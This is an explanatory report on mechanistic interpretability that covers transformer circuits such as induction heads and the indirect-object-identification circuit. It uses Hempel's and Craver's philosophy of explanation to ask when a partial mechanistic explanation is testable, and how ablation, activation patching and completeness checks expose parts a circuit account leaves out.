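# When a partial mechanistic explanation of a neural network can be completed and tested

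## What does a mechanistic explanation of a model's behaviour consist of?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data. Engineers choose the procedure but not what the weights end up doing, and the weights come without labels. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares explaining such a network to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code.

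The meaning of "mechanistic" has changed since then. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses of the word, one of which describes a paper's authors rather than its methods. This report uses their narrow technical sense, in which a mechanistic explanation makes a causal claim about the steps inside the network that lead from input to output. A correlation between internal activity and the output doesn't qualify.

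### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, so a token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

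Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. Every position in the text has its own vector, and researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. With h for the stream, one layer does this:

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

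Attn stands for the layer's attention heads and MLP for its multilayer perceptron. The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Since layers only add to the stream, its final value is the starting vector plus the contributions of every attention head and MLP. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream at the final position into logits. Transformers are open to analysis in large part because this additive design lets a researcher remove one contribution from the sum and see what happens.

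Attention heads are the only part of the network that moves information between positions. A head multiplies the stream at the current position by one matrix to get a query vector, and the stream at each position so far by another matrix to get key vectors. The dot product of the query with a key is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax turns these products into weights that sum to one, and a head "attends to" the positions that get large weights. Two further matrices extract and convert information from those positions, and the head adds a weighted mix of the results to the stream at the current position. The first two matrices determine where the head takes information from and the other two determine what it takes, so researchers can study each pair separately.

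An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by another matrix. The entries of the intermediate vector are the layer's neurons. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. They have been much harder to explain than attention heads, so Elhage and colleagues left them out of the small models they analysed.

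Researchers say that parts "read from" and "write to" the residual stream. This is shorthand for the multiplications and additions above.

### Behaviours, components, features and circuits

Researchers first fix a target behaviour, an input-output pattern defined by a set of inputs and a measure of the output, because a question like "How does the model do grammar?" is too loose for a mechanistic answer. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, give subject-verb agreement as an example. The model is expected to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are", and the contrasting input "The key on the cabinet" with a singular one. Changing the inputs or the measure changes the target behaviour, and may change its explanation too.

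A component is a part of the network's architecture, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a neuron. Components are awkward units of explanation because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so many researchers work with features. A feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity, often a direction in the space of vectors, that researchers take to represent something, such as the colour blue or the refusal of a request. A claim to have found a refusal feature is a hypothesis and can be wrong, because the network's design doesn't guarantee that such a feature exists, as it does for an attention head. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that a feature should be causally relevant as well as predictive, meaning that turning it up or down should change the related behaviour. They add that a direction that steers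 a model towards or away from refusal may not be the only structure that does so.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components or features, with their connections, said to produce a target behaviour. Researchers differ on how small the subset has to be. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the smallest subset that reproduces the behaviour, generally no more than 5% of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest one.

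### The induction circuit

The standard first example comes from the two-layer models of Elhage and colleagues. Take a text of the form "A B … A", where A and B can be any tokens. Many transformers raise the score of B as the next token. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the score of "sat" goes up. Two attention heads in different layers produce this effect:

1. At every position, a head in the first layer (the previous-token head) attends to the position just before and adds a copy of that token's identity to the current stream. The stream at B now holds a record that A came before it.
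2. At the final A, a head in a later layer (the induction head) forms its query from the current token, A. It forms its keys from the records of preceding tokens, and largely ignores the tokens at those positions themselves. The query for A therefore matches the key at B's position.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds at that position, B, and adds to B's logit.

One head can't do this alone. The attention a head gives to a position depends on the streams at that position and at the current one. The stream at B contains no information about A unless an earlier layer has copied it there. Induction heads therefore appear in models with two or more attention layers but not in ordinary one-layer models.

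*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) later defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head has to attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and it has to raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the statistics of English can't help a head predict the next one.

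### Ablation

The simplest way to test this account is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and checking whether the behaviour survives. A researcher replaces the previous-token head's output with zeros, its average over many texts, or its output on another text. If the account is right, B should lose the boost that the repetition gave it. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of this general kind in their study of 34 transformers, but none on the full-scale models.

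A fall in B's logit is evidence that the head matters, but it is weaker evidence than it looks when the replacement is zero, because real activity is seldom zero. Hanna and colleagues warn that the network may fail only because the experiment has pushed it into a state it never meets in normal use. Replacing the activity with an average is less disruptive but can cause the same problem. Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because some models contain backup heads that normally contribute little to a task but take over when another head is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the ablated head looked far less important than it was.

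Even a clear ablation result does not establish what the previous-token head does. The head might record which token came before, or it might supply a general signal that later heads need in order to work. Ablating it breaks the prediction of B in either case.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher picks two inputs that differ in one respect, runs the network on one of them and saves its internal activity. The researcher then runs the network on the other input, replacing one piece of its activity with the saved copy. Heimersheim and Nanda copy activity from a run on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and compare the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" to find where the model handles the landmark. The two prompts share their language, their grammar and the kind of fact they ask for, so a change in the output comes from the different landmark.

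For the induction circuit, a suitable pair is "A B … A" and "D B … A", which differ only in the token before B. Copying the previous-token head's output at B's position from the D text into the A text changes the record there from A to D. The query for A then has no match, so B's logit should fall. This is called noising, and it tests whether the original activity was necessary to keep the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction, called denoising, tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The record changes from D to A, so B's logit should rise even though the D text contains no earlier A.

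Noising and denoising can give different answers. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". When the contrasting input is random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, because losing any one of them breaks the result. Denoising one item at a time identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output, for example, does nothing while "Peace" is still missing. The pattern reverses when parts are redundant. If either of two heads is enough to produce the result, noising one changes nothing, but denoising identifies both.

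When a patch doesn't change the output, the patched location may still contain the relevant information, which may be useless without a second piece that the patch left out. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, makes a common mistake when it states that an unchanged output means the information was somewhere else.

A positive result also has limits. It concerns only the difference between the two inputs. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find the parts that distinguish the two politicians, but will miss any part that marks the answer as a country, because the answer to both prompts is a country. Patching also shows that some activity carries the relevant difference, but not what the component does to produce that activity. The swap of A for D would give the same result whether the head records just the preceding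 token or the last several. The latter is plausible, because Elhage and colleagues found a bug after publication in the code behind one diagram, and the corrected version showed two of their induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Parts, roles and combination

A mechanistic explanation makes claims about which parts of the model are involved in a behaviour, what each part does, and how the parts combine. An explanation can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

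Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, contains induction heads that work differently. At the final A, the earlier head attends to the previous A and copies that token's position. The induction head shifts this position forward by one to attend to B. "An earlier head and a later head together produce the prediction of B" is true of both versions, and ablating the earlier head should weaken the prediction in both. This description may be correct as a list of parts, but it doesn't specify whether the earlier head records preceding tokens or finds the position of the previous A.

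Different components can also carry out the same computation. In a two-layer model, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced an induction circuit that runs mainly through an MLP layer, which the textbook version doesn't need. The essential computation was the same, but a list of the textbook circuit's components would have been wrong for this model.

A component's role is hard to identify without knowing its connections. On its own, the previous-token head copies the preceding token for no obvious purpose, and Elhage and colleagues remark that anyone who missed its link to the induction head would totally misunderstand it. A description of a role can also be only partly correct. In a replication published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured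 how much of the damage from ablation this avoided. For the previous-token head, "attend to the token just before" recovered 99%. For the induction head, a rule based on exact "A B … A" matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

How much is missing also depends on where the explanation is supposed to start and stop. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that under a stricter definition, which requires the whole causal path from input to output, induction heads are only one component of an explanation. A full explanation would also have to cover how the model identifies the input as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the right place to predicting B. In a small enough model, researchers can explain most or all of this path. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context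 Learning* (2025) presents the weights of a two-layer, attention-only model with a vocabulary of 32 tokens as a complete description of its behaviour.

Explanations of larger models are usually less detailed. Barez and colleagues give a typical example: "This MLP retrieves factual knowledge about Paris". The sentence names a part, and causal experiments may well support that choice, but "retrieves" only labels the part's role without explaining it. The sentence leaves out how the layer's input selects that fact, which other parts contribute, and what later layers do with the output.

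### Two senses of "post hoc"

In machine learning, a "post hoc" explanation is one that researchers extract from a model after training, instead of building the model to be interpretable from the start. Nearly everything described so far is post hoc in this sense, which is not a flaw.

From here on, "post-hoc story" has the older sense of an account fitted to results already seen, with no stated result that would count against it. Elhage and colleagues studied models that were already trained, but their account of induction heads isn't a story of this kind. They picked out the heads for their unusually strong connection to the previous-token head and then examined that same connection, and they asked themselves whether this was circular. But the account also required the connection to favour matches between identical tokens, which they could measure in the weights. Selecting the heads this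 way didn't guarantee that property, so the measurement could have counted against the account.

That example is both detailed and testable, but most accounts of large models are not detailed. This raises two questions. When can an incomplete account, which philosophers call an explanation sketch, be stated so that evidence could refute it? And what would someone have to add to complete it? These questions need separate answers because even a bare claim that one attention head matters can fail a test, while an account that describes every step may never be tested.

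## When can an incomplete explanation still be tested?

Philosophers first argued about this question in connection with history, where almost every explanation leaves something out. In 1942 the philosopher of science Carl Hempel argued in *The Function of General Laws in History* that historians explain events in the same way as physicists, only less fully. *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) blames Hempel's paper for several decades of fruitless debate, and most philosophers of history have since dropped its main thesis. But Hempel's paper also offers a way to tell an unfinished explanation from an empty one, which does not depend on his main thesis.

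### Hempel's explanation sketch

On Hempel's theory, to explain an event is to deduce it. The explanation states certain conditions, C₁ to Cₙ, and certain general laws, L₁ to Lₘ. There has to be good evidence for all of them, and the event E has to follow by logic:

C₁, …, Cₙ and L₁, …, Lₘ together imply E

His example is a car radiator that cracks on a cold night. The conditions include an iron radiator full of water, a tight lid and a drop in temperature from 39 °F to 25 °F. The laws describe how water freezes and how pressure rises when it freezes in a closed space. Together with the amount of pressure the iron can bear, these conditions and laws imply that the radiator will crack.

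Historians rarely write anything like this. Hempel replied that they mostly offer explanation sketches. The philosopher William Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), quotes Hempel's definition of a sketch as giving "a more or less vague indication" of the relevant laws and conditions. A sketch needs filling out through further research and suggests where to look.

A pseudo-explanation can sound as informative as an explanation sketch. Hempel's examples include explaining an event by the historical destiny of a race, or by a principle of historical justice. He objects to these because nobody can describe, even roughly, an investigation that would bear on them, not because they are vague. Such an investigation can be described for a sketch, such as the claim, which Hempel also discusses, that farmers left the Dust Bowl for California because of drought and sandstorms. The claim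 leaves out a great deal, including why some farmers stayed, but a historian can still check whether the worst-hit districts lost the most people, and might find that debt mattered more than dust.

Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), later separated sketches from two milder kinds of incompleteness. An elliptical explanation, such as "The butter melted because I put it in a hot pan," omits laws that everyone takes for granted and anyone could add on request. Hempel considers it fairly harmless. A partial explanation is worse, because it explains less than it appears to. Sigmund Freud once wrote "Thursday, October 20th" on a page of notes from September. He attributed the slip to a wish that the date would come, because he had few patients and one had just written that she would arrive that day. Even if Freud was right about wishes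 and slips, it follows only that his slip would express the wish in some way, not that it would take this particular form. An explanation sketch is looser than either. Hempel admits that no strict rule sorts accounts into the three categories, since the answer depends partly on what the speaker meant and took for granted.

Explanations of neural networks can have the same kind of shortfall as Freud's, and it is easy to miss. If a layer supplies "facts about Paris", that may explain why a model completes a sentence with something French, but not why it gives "Paris" a higher logit than "France".

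Hempel also rejected the idea that a complete explanation must explain every fact and law it relies on. That would require further facts and laws, which would need explaining in turn, without end. So every explanation relies on some facts or laws that it leaves unexplained, but scientists can still test these and find strong support for them.

### Two ways to fill out a sketch badly

Dray thought historians could explain events without laws. In *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, the second chapter of his book, he imagines a logician trying to extract a law from the statement that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies harmed France. The logician proposes "Rulers who pursue policies detrimental to their subjects' interests become unpopular". The historian won't accept that this is always true, so the logician has to change it.

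The logician can make the law vaguer, either by making it more general or by adding "usually". Dray objects that the more general such a law becomes, the harder it is to think of anything it rules out. Adding "usually" causes a similar problem, because a law about what usually happens would fit the case just as well if Louis had died popular. The dispute over such laws has continued, and Schumann (2019), in *Can Normic Laws Save Hempel’s Model of Historical Explanation*, criticises a recent attempt to rescue Hempel's theory with laws about what normally happens.

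Alternatively, the logician can add detail to the law to meet each of the historian's objections. The logician first adds foreign wars, the persecution of religious minorities and a parasitic court, then adds that people blamed the king himself and that he offered them no "bread and circuses". The final version is so specific that it may apply to Louis XIV and nobody else, in which case the only evidence for the law is the event it was meant to explain.

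Dray's argument is convincing against its target, Hempel's theory of laws. It also shows that completing a sketch can make an explanation longer without making it more testable, and may make it less so. A researcher who wants to know why a model gave one answer to one prompt can make the same mistake by adding components to a list until the list reproduces that answer. Nobody can rerun seventeenth-century France without the wars, but a researcher can rerun a network with any part altered, and on as many new prompts as the target behaviour covers. If an explanation of a network rests on only one case, it is usually because the researcher chose not to test more.

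Michael Scriven, another critic of Hempel, took completing a sketch to mean adding conditions until they entail the event. Dray's logician did this and ended up with a law about one king. *Newman and Explanation-Sketches* reports the philosopher Fred Newman's reply that Scriven had misread Hempel. Newman is at least partly right, because Hempel allowed that research might show that the sketch had named the wrong factors altogether, so he didn't see filling it out as only adding conditions.

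Scriven's positive proposal is more useful here. *On the Confirmation of Explanation in History* (1980) describes how a historian who has a set of possible causes can confirm one of them relative to that set, without confirming any general law. Detectives work in much the same way, and both risk leaving the true cause out of the set.

One of Scriven's examples shows how such a comparison can work. A resistance group blows up a bridge with dynamite just before an atom bomb explodes directly above it. Such a bomb always destroys a bridge, so it seems to explain why the bridge is gone. Scriven concluded that Hempel's theory needed an extra condition to exclude this explanation. Hempel answered that the explanation is false because it assumes the bridge was still standing when the pressure wave arrived. The dynamite and bomb explanations imply the same outcome but differ on the state of the bridge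 a moment earlier. Two explanations of a network can likewise imply the same output but different intermediate activity, which researchers can record and alter.

### Mechanism sketches and schemas

Many philosophers who gave up on laws turned to mechanisms. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), the classic statement in biology, describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a certain end state from a certain starting state. In a diagram such as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, such as binding or rotating. If nobody can say which activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap there.

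An incomplete description of a mechanism can be a schema or a sketch. A mechanism schema is abstract, but scientists can fill in its terms with known parts and activities. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema because biologists can explain how each arrow works. A mechanism sketch has gaps that nobody can fill yet. The same wording or diagram can be either, depending on what scientists know, so a sketch can become a schema as they learn more. In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, "the induction head copies the token" belongs to a schema because they could identify the matrices that do the copying. The same statement about a large model may be a sketch if nobody can yet identify the parts responsible.

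Machamer and colleagues give a historical example of a sketch, a diagram of protein synthesis that the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew in 1953. A protein is a chain of amino acids in a definite order. The diagram covered the energy supply, the activation of the amino acids and their incorporation into the chain, but it had no step that could put them in order and didn't show DNA or RNA. It still made a testable claim, that the whole process takes place in particles called microsomes. Experiments could have refuted this, but biologists later found that microsomes consist of ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, along with other material. Zamecnik recalled in 1999 that his group had known since 1944 that DNA needed a role, so the gap in the diagram didn't come from ignorance of the problem.

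Every mechanistic description stops at some level of detail. Molecular biologists normally stop at molecules and chemical bonds, which Machamer and colleagues call "bottoming out". Neural networks are unusual because their bottom level is arithmetic, and anyone with access to the weights knows every number in it. A complete list of the weights would not help anyone understand the network, though. Researchers lack the middle level, which would show which of the many millions of operations together make up a step that a person could describe.

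### Craver's two scales

Some gaps in an explanation are hard to see because a word stands in for the missing part. Carl Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), calls such words filler terms and lists "activate", "encode", "process" and "represent" among them. They do no harm as long as everyone remembers that they are placeholders, or can replace them with something known, as with "coding" in DNA. People who forget this believe they understand a process when they only have a label for it. Neuroscientists disparagingly call colleagues whose diagrams consist of such labels "boxologists".

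Craver rates models on two separate scales. The first concerns how much the model leaves out, and runs from a sketch to an ideally complete description. The second concerns whether the model describes the system's real parts and activities, and runs from how-possibly to how-actually. A how-possibly model describes parts that could produce the behaviour, perhaps with no evidence that they exist. A how-actually model describes the parts that do produce it. How-plausibly models lie between the two and fit what scientists already know about the system.

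Completeness and correctness need to be rated on separate scales. A slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths on two logarithmic scales, and an engineer can describe every step. That description would be a complete but wrong account of how most people multiply. In contrast, the claim "This attention head contributes to the behaviour" gives almost no detail, but a careful ablation can show that it is true.

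Dray had earlier used "how-possibly" in a different sense. In *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, another chapter of his book, he describes radio listeners who hear that a baseball player has caught a ball at the top of a twenty-foot fence. They don't understand how he could have reached it until they learn that he climbed a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform. For Dray this is a finished explanation, because it removes the reason for thinking the catch impossible, and the ladder was really there. A how-possibly model in Craver's sense, by contrast, is a guess that still needs evidence.

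Craver's main example is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. An impulse is a brief change in voltage that travels along a nerve fibre as sodium flows in and potassium flows out. Hodgkin and Huxley measured these currents in the giant nerve fibre of the squid and fitted equations to them. The current through a patch of the fibre's membrane is

I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − V_K) + g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + g_L(V − V_L)

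V is the voltage across the membrane and C is the membrane's capacitance, so the first term is the current that charges the membrane. The other terms are the potassium, sodium and small leak currents. In each, g is the maximum conductance, or how easily the ions can pass at most, and the bracket is the voltage that drives them. The variables n, m and h, which lie between 0 and 1 and change with the voltage, determine how permeable the membrane is to potassium and sodium at any moment.

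The model did well on a demanding test. Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted its equations to experiments in which they held the voltage fixed, so the fibre couldn't produce a normal impulse. The equations still predicted that an impulse would travel at 18.8 metres per second, against a measured 21.2. But they don't explain how the membrane changes its permeability. Hodgkin and Huxley used the fourth power of n because it fitted the curves well enough. It suggests that four particles must all be in place before potassium can pass, and they had something like this in mind. They warned, however, that the equations' success was no evidence for this mechanism, because equations of a very different form might have fitted equally well.

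Craver shares their modest view of the model, which he thinks summarised the behaviour and was at best a sketch of the mechanism that later researchers filled in. Machamer and colleagues describe part of what those researchers found. A positively charged spiral in a membrane protein rotates when the voltage changes, which opens a pore. Other sections of the protein then bend into the pore, and their charges make it selective for sodium. Arnon Levy, in *What Was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014), objects that the original model was already explanatory. He argues that it leaves out molecular detail on purpose, to show how the behaviour of the whole cell results from many small events. The two sides disagree about what was missing in 1952, but both can accept that the predicted speed could have turned out badly wrong.

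### Does a functional explanation need parts?

Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience*, apply the idea of a sketch to all of cognitive psychology. Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into simpler abilities, without saying which parts of the brain are responsible. For example, answering a quiz question requires identifying the subject, working out what the question is about and recalling the answer. Piccinini and Craver argue that this kind of explanation, called a functional analysis, is a mechanism sketch that becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone supplies the missing structural details. Parts of the brain must have these simpler abilities, so discoveries about those parts can show that the psychologist has divided the task wrongly.

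Daniel Weiskopf (2011) replies in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* that the steps of a good psychological model may not correspond to parts of the brain. One step might involve many parts, each of which also serves other steps. He argues that such a model can still meet the usual standards for a good explanation. If so, leaving out the parts doesn't make the model incomplete, and finding them would produce a different explanation rather than complete the first.

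If Piccinini and Craver are right, a long and unsuccessful search for whatever does the recalling should make psychologists doubt that recall is a separate step. On Weiskopf's view, it may only show that the step is spread out. Neural networks give Weiskopf some support, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. But even a spread-out step has to make a difference somewhere in the network, so a researcher who offers a functional analysis as a mechanistic explanation has to name something to alter as a test, even if it is a direction across thousands of neurons. Otherwise the only evidence is the model's answers, and many different procedures can give the same answers.

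### An example: "the MLP layer looks up the fact"

Suppose a researcher explains how a language model knows where the Louvre is by saying that "the MLP layer looks up the fact". "The MLP layer" names a component, which the researcher can ablate. If the model still names the right city afterwards, that is evidence against the claim that the lookup happens in this layer. "Looks up" is a filler term. It suggests a dictionary, but it doesn't specify what the layer uses as the word or what the entry contains.

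There are at least two ways to fill it in. Both are simplified versions of ideas that researchers have had about factual recall.

- **Single fact.** The layer's neurons respond to a combination of the landmark and the question. For the Louvre and "which city?", they add "Paris" to the residual stream. For the Louvre and "which year?", they add the year.
- **Bundle.** The neurons respond to the landmark alone. Whatever the question is, they add a whole bundle of facts about the Louvre, including its city and its opening year. Attention heads in later layers pick out the fact that the question asks for.

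Activation patching can separate these two explanations, but ablation can't, because both imply that the model will do worse without the layer. The prompts should put the question before the landmark, as in "City of the Louvre:" and "Opening year of the Louvre:". Information only moves forward through the text, so the layer can use the question when it processes the landmark's name only if the question comes first.

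The researcher runs the model on one of these prompts and saves the layer's output at the last token of "Louvre". The next step is to run the model on "City of the Colosseum:" and replace the layer's output at the last token of "Colosseum" with the saved copy. The measure is the logit of "Paris". Replacing the output might shift this logit for reasons that have nothing to do with the Louvre, so the researcher repeats the procedure with the Prado, which is in Madrid, and subtracts that result. The two fillings then imply the following:

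| Prompt that supplies the saved output | Single fact | Bundle |
|---|---|---|
| City of the Louvre: | "Paris" rises | "Paris" rises |
| Opening year of the Louvre: | "Paris" doesn't rise | "Paris" rises |

The second row matters most. If the layer retrieves single facts, its output on the year prompt contains a year and no city. If it retrieves bundles, the output also contains the city, and the later heads will extract it because the Colosseum prompt requires a city.

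With d for the rise in the logit, the result comes down to a ratio:

r = d(year prompt) / d(city prompt)

A ratio near 0 favours single facts, and a ratio near 1 favours the bundle. If the city prompt has no effect either, the ratio is meaningless and the result would count against both fillings, at least for this layer and position. A ratio of 0.5 would not fit either filling as stated. The researcher should therefore decide before the experiment how close to 0 or 1 the ratio must be, and use many landmarks instead of one.

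Whichever filling passes the test will still be incomplete, because "respond to" and "pick out" are also filler terms, and nobody has yet specified which neurons are involved or how the later heads retrieve the right fact. This doesn't weaken the test, because the two fillings make different predictions that don't depend on those details.

An explanation can be worded so that no result would count against it: "The MLP layer looks up the fact, drawing on other parts of the model as the context requires." If patching the layer changes the answer, we can say the layer looked up the fact, and if it doesn't, we can say other parts of the model supplied it. If the year prompt raises "Paris", the layer retrieves broadly in this context, and if not, it retrieves narrowly. This version sounds more careful than the original sentence but rules out less, which is the same problem as with Dray's overgeneral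 law.

Such excuses for a failed prediction are tempting because they can be true. Some models do have backup heads, for example. But a researcher who blames a backup can name the component and predict that the model will answer wrongly when both the backup and the original component are disabled. The excuse then becomes another partial explanation that can be tested.

### Falsifiability as part of a definition

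In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) include testability in their definition of the field. They define mechanistic interpretability as the practice of producing explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the wider system around it. An ontic explanation refers to things that are really in the network. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces the steps from cause to effect, and a falsifiable one has testable consequences that could turn out to be false.

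The bundle account meets the last condition, falsifiability, since a ratio near 0 would count against it. It is less clear whether the account meets the causal-mechanistic condition. If that condition requires an unbroken chain of steps, no sketch satisfies it, and very few explanations of large models would qualify as mechanistic interpretability. A more lenient reading, which requires causal claims about some of the steps, fits what researchers publish. The definition is more useful if it strictly requires falsifiability but treats the completeness of the chain as a matter of degree.

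An old objection to asking this of single explanations is that a prediction never follows from a hypothesis alone. The bundle account predicts a rise in "Paris" only if the model knows where the Louvre is, the saved output works normally in its new surroundings and the researcher has picked the right layer. When the prediction fails, any of these could be at fault. According to Machamer and colleagues, biologists check whether such a failure is reproducible, look for the part of the schema that is causing it, and revise that part or, if necessary, start again. Imre Lakatos, in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), concluded that we should judge a whole series of theories. Scientists protect a core idea and keep changing the assumptions around it, and the research programme is healthy as long as the changes lead to successful new predictions.

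This describes the field's broadest ideas well. The claim that networks represent concepts as directions will survive any number of failed searches for particular directions, and it probably should. It would be a mistake to be as patient with a claim about one layer and one kind of fact. Most of the assumptions behind the Louvre experiment are easy to check. The researcher can ask the model where the Louvre is, and can use the city prompt to test whether patching works at that layer. If both checks succeed and the prediction still fails, the account is probably wrong.

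In the 1950s, biologists rejected a specific sketch of how proteins form but kept the broader idea behind it for a time. The physicist George Gamow proposed that proteins form directly on DNA, with amino acids fitting into holes in the double helix. This sketch was specific enough to be shown wrong. According to Machamer and colleagues, James Watson already knew of biochemical evidence that proteins don't form on DNA, so he kept the holes but moved them to RNA. Biologists later replaced the broader idea, that amino acids fall into order by fitting into holes in a nucleic acid, with one based mainly on hydrogen bonding.

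## How do researchers check whether a circuit has missing parts?

An explanation may pass a well-designed test and still leave out components that the network uses for the target behaviour. Researchers can search for these missing components, but the search won't reveal filler terms.

Most checks for missing components go back to a single circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described this circuit in unusual detail and then looked for components they had missed.

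### The indirect object identification circuit

The task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the sentence and John is the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates. They measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the subject's name. The average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

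A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the other. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small does much the same with 26 attention heads.

They traced the circuit backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later part of the network. Path patching changes it only for a chosen receiver and holds the other heads at their original values, so it measures the head's direct effect on that receiver. The replacement activity came from the same sentence with three unrelated names, none of which appeared twice. With the logits as the receiver, a few heads in the last layers stood out. Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that affected the queries of those heads, and continued back to the early layers. They sorted what they found into seven classes:

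| Class | Heads | Role in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy the subject's identity to the position after its first mention |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Supply the same information with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the sentence, so that the name movers attend less to "John" |
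| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do the name movers' job if those are missing |

Wang and colleagues listed the gaps in their account. They didn't know how the S-inhibition heads come to attend to the second "John", or exactly what the information about position consists of. They also left out the MLP layers. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them lowered the average logit difference to −1.1, which means the model now favoured the wrong name.

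The incomplete explanation still implied that if the model excludes a name because it appears twice, repeating the other name as well should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives her something. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, against 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit, so the result supports the general idea of duplicate detection more than it supports the 26 heads.

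### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined three criteria for testing the list of heads itself. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when the circuit runs alone, with every other head's output replaced by its average over the three-name sentences. C \ K is the circuit with the parts in K removed in the same way.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
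- **Completeness:** for every subset K of C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small.
- **Minimality:** for every part v of C, there is some set K of other parts in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Faithfulness is the special case of completeness in which K is empty.

The gap in faithfulness was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score of 3.56. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with only 13 of the 26 heads, and no negative or backup name movers. Its gap was 0.1, which makes it the better circuit if faithfulness is the only test. This is probably partly because the effects of the missing heads cancel out. Removing the two negative heads raises the circuit's score to 4.07, so removing some helpful heads too can bring it back towards 3.56.

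Completeness is much harder to check, because a set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues removed random subsets, then whole classes of heads, and the circuit's score stayed close to the model's each time. Then they ran a greedy search, which builds a set one head at a time by choosing the heads whose removal changes the circuit's score most. The search found gaps between the circuit and the model as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. One set combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Such mixtures were hard to interpret, so Wang and colleagues could tell that the circuit was incomplete but couldn't identify the missing parts.

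In the minimality test, removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of K, the set of other heads already removed. For the weakest heads, the effect is very small and appears only after a large group of other heads has been removed.

### An example with two redundant heads

Suppose a model contains two heads, P and Q, and scores 3 with either one or both present. A researcher finds P and proposes it as the whole circuit.

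| Removed from both | Score of the circuit {P} | Score of the model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful, and no test that leaves P in place would show that Q is missing. If researchers remove P from both the circuit and the model, the model still has Q, but the circuit has nothing left.

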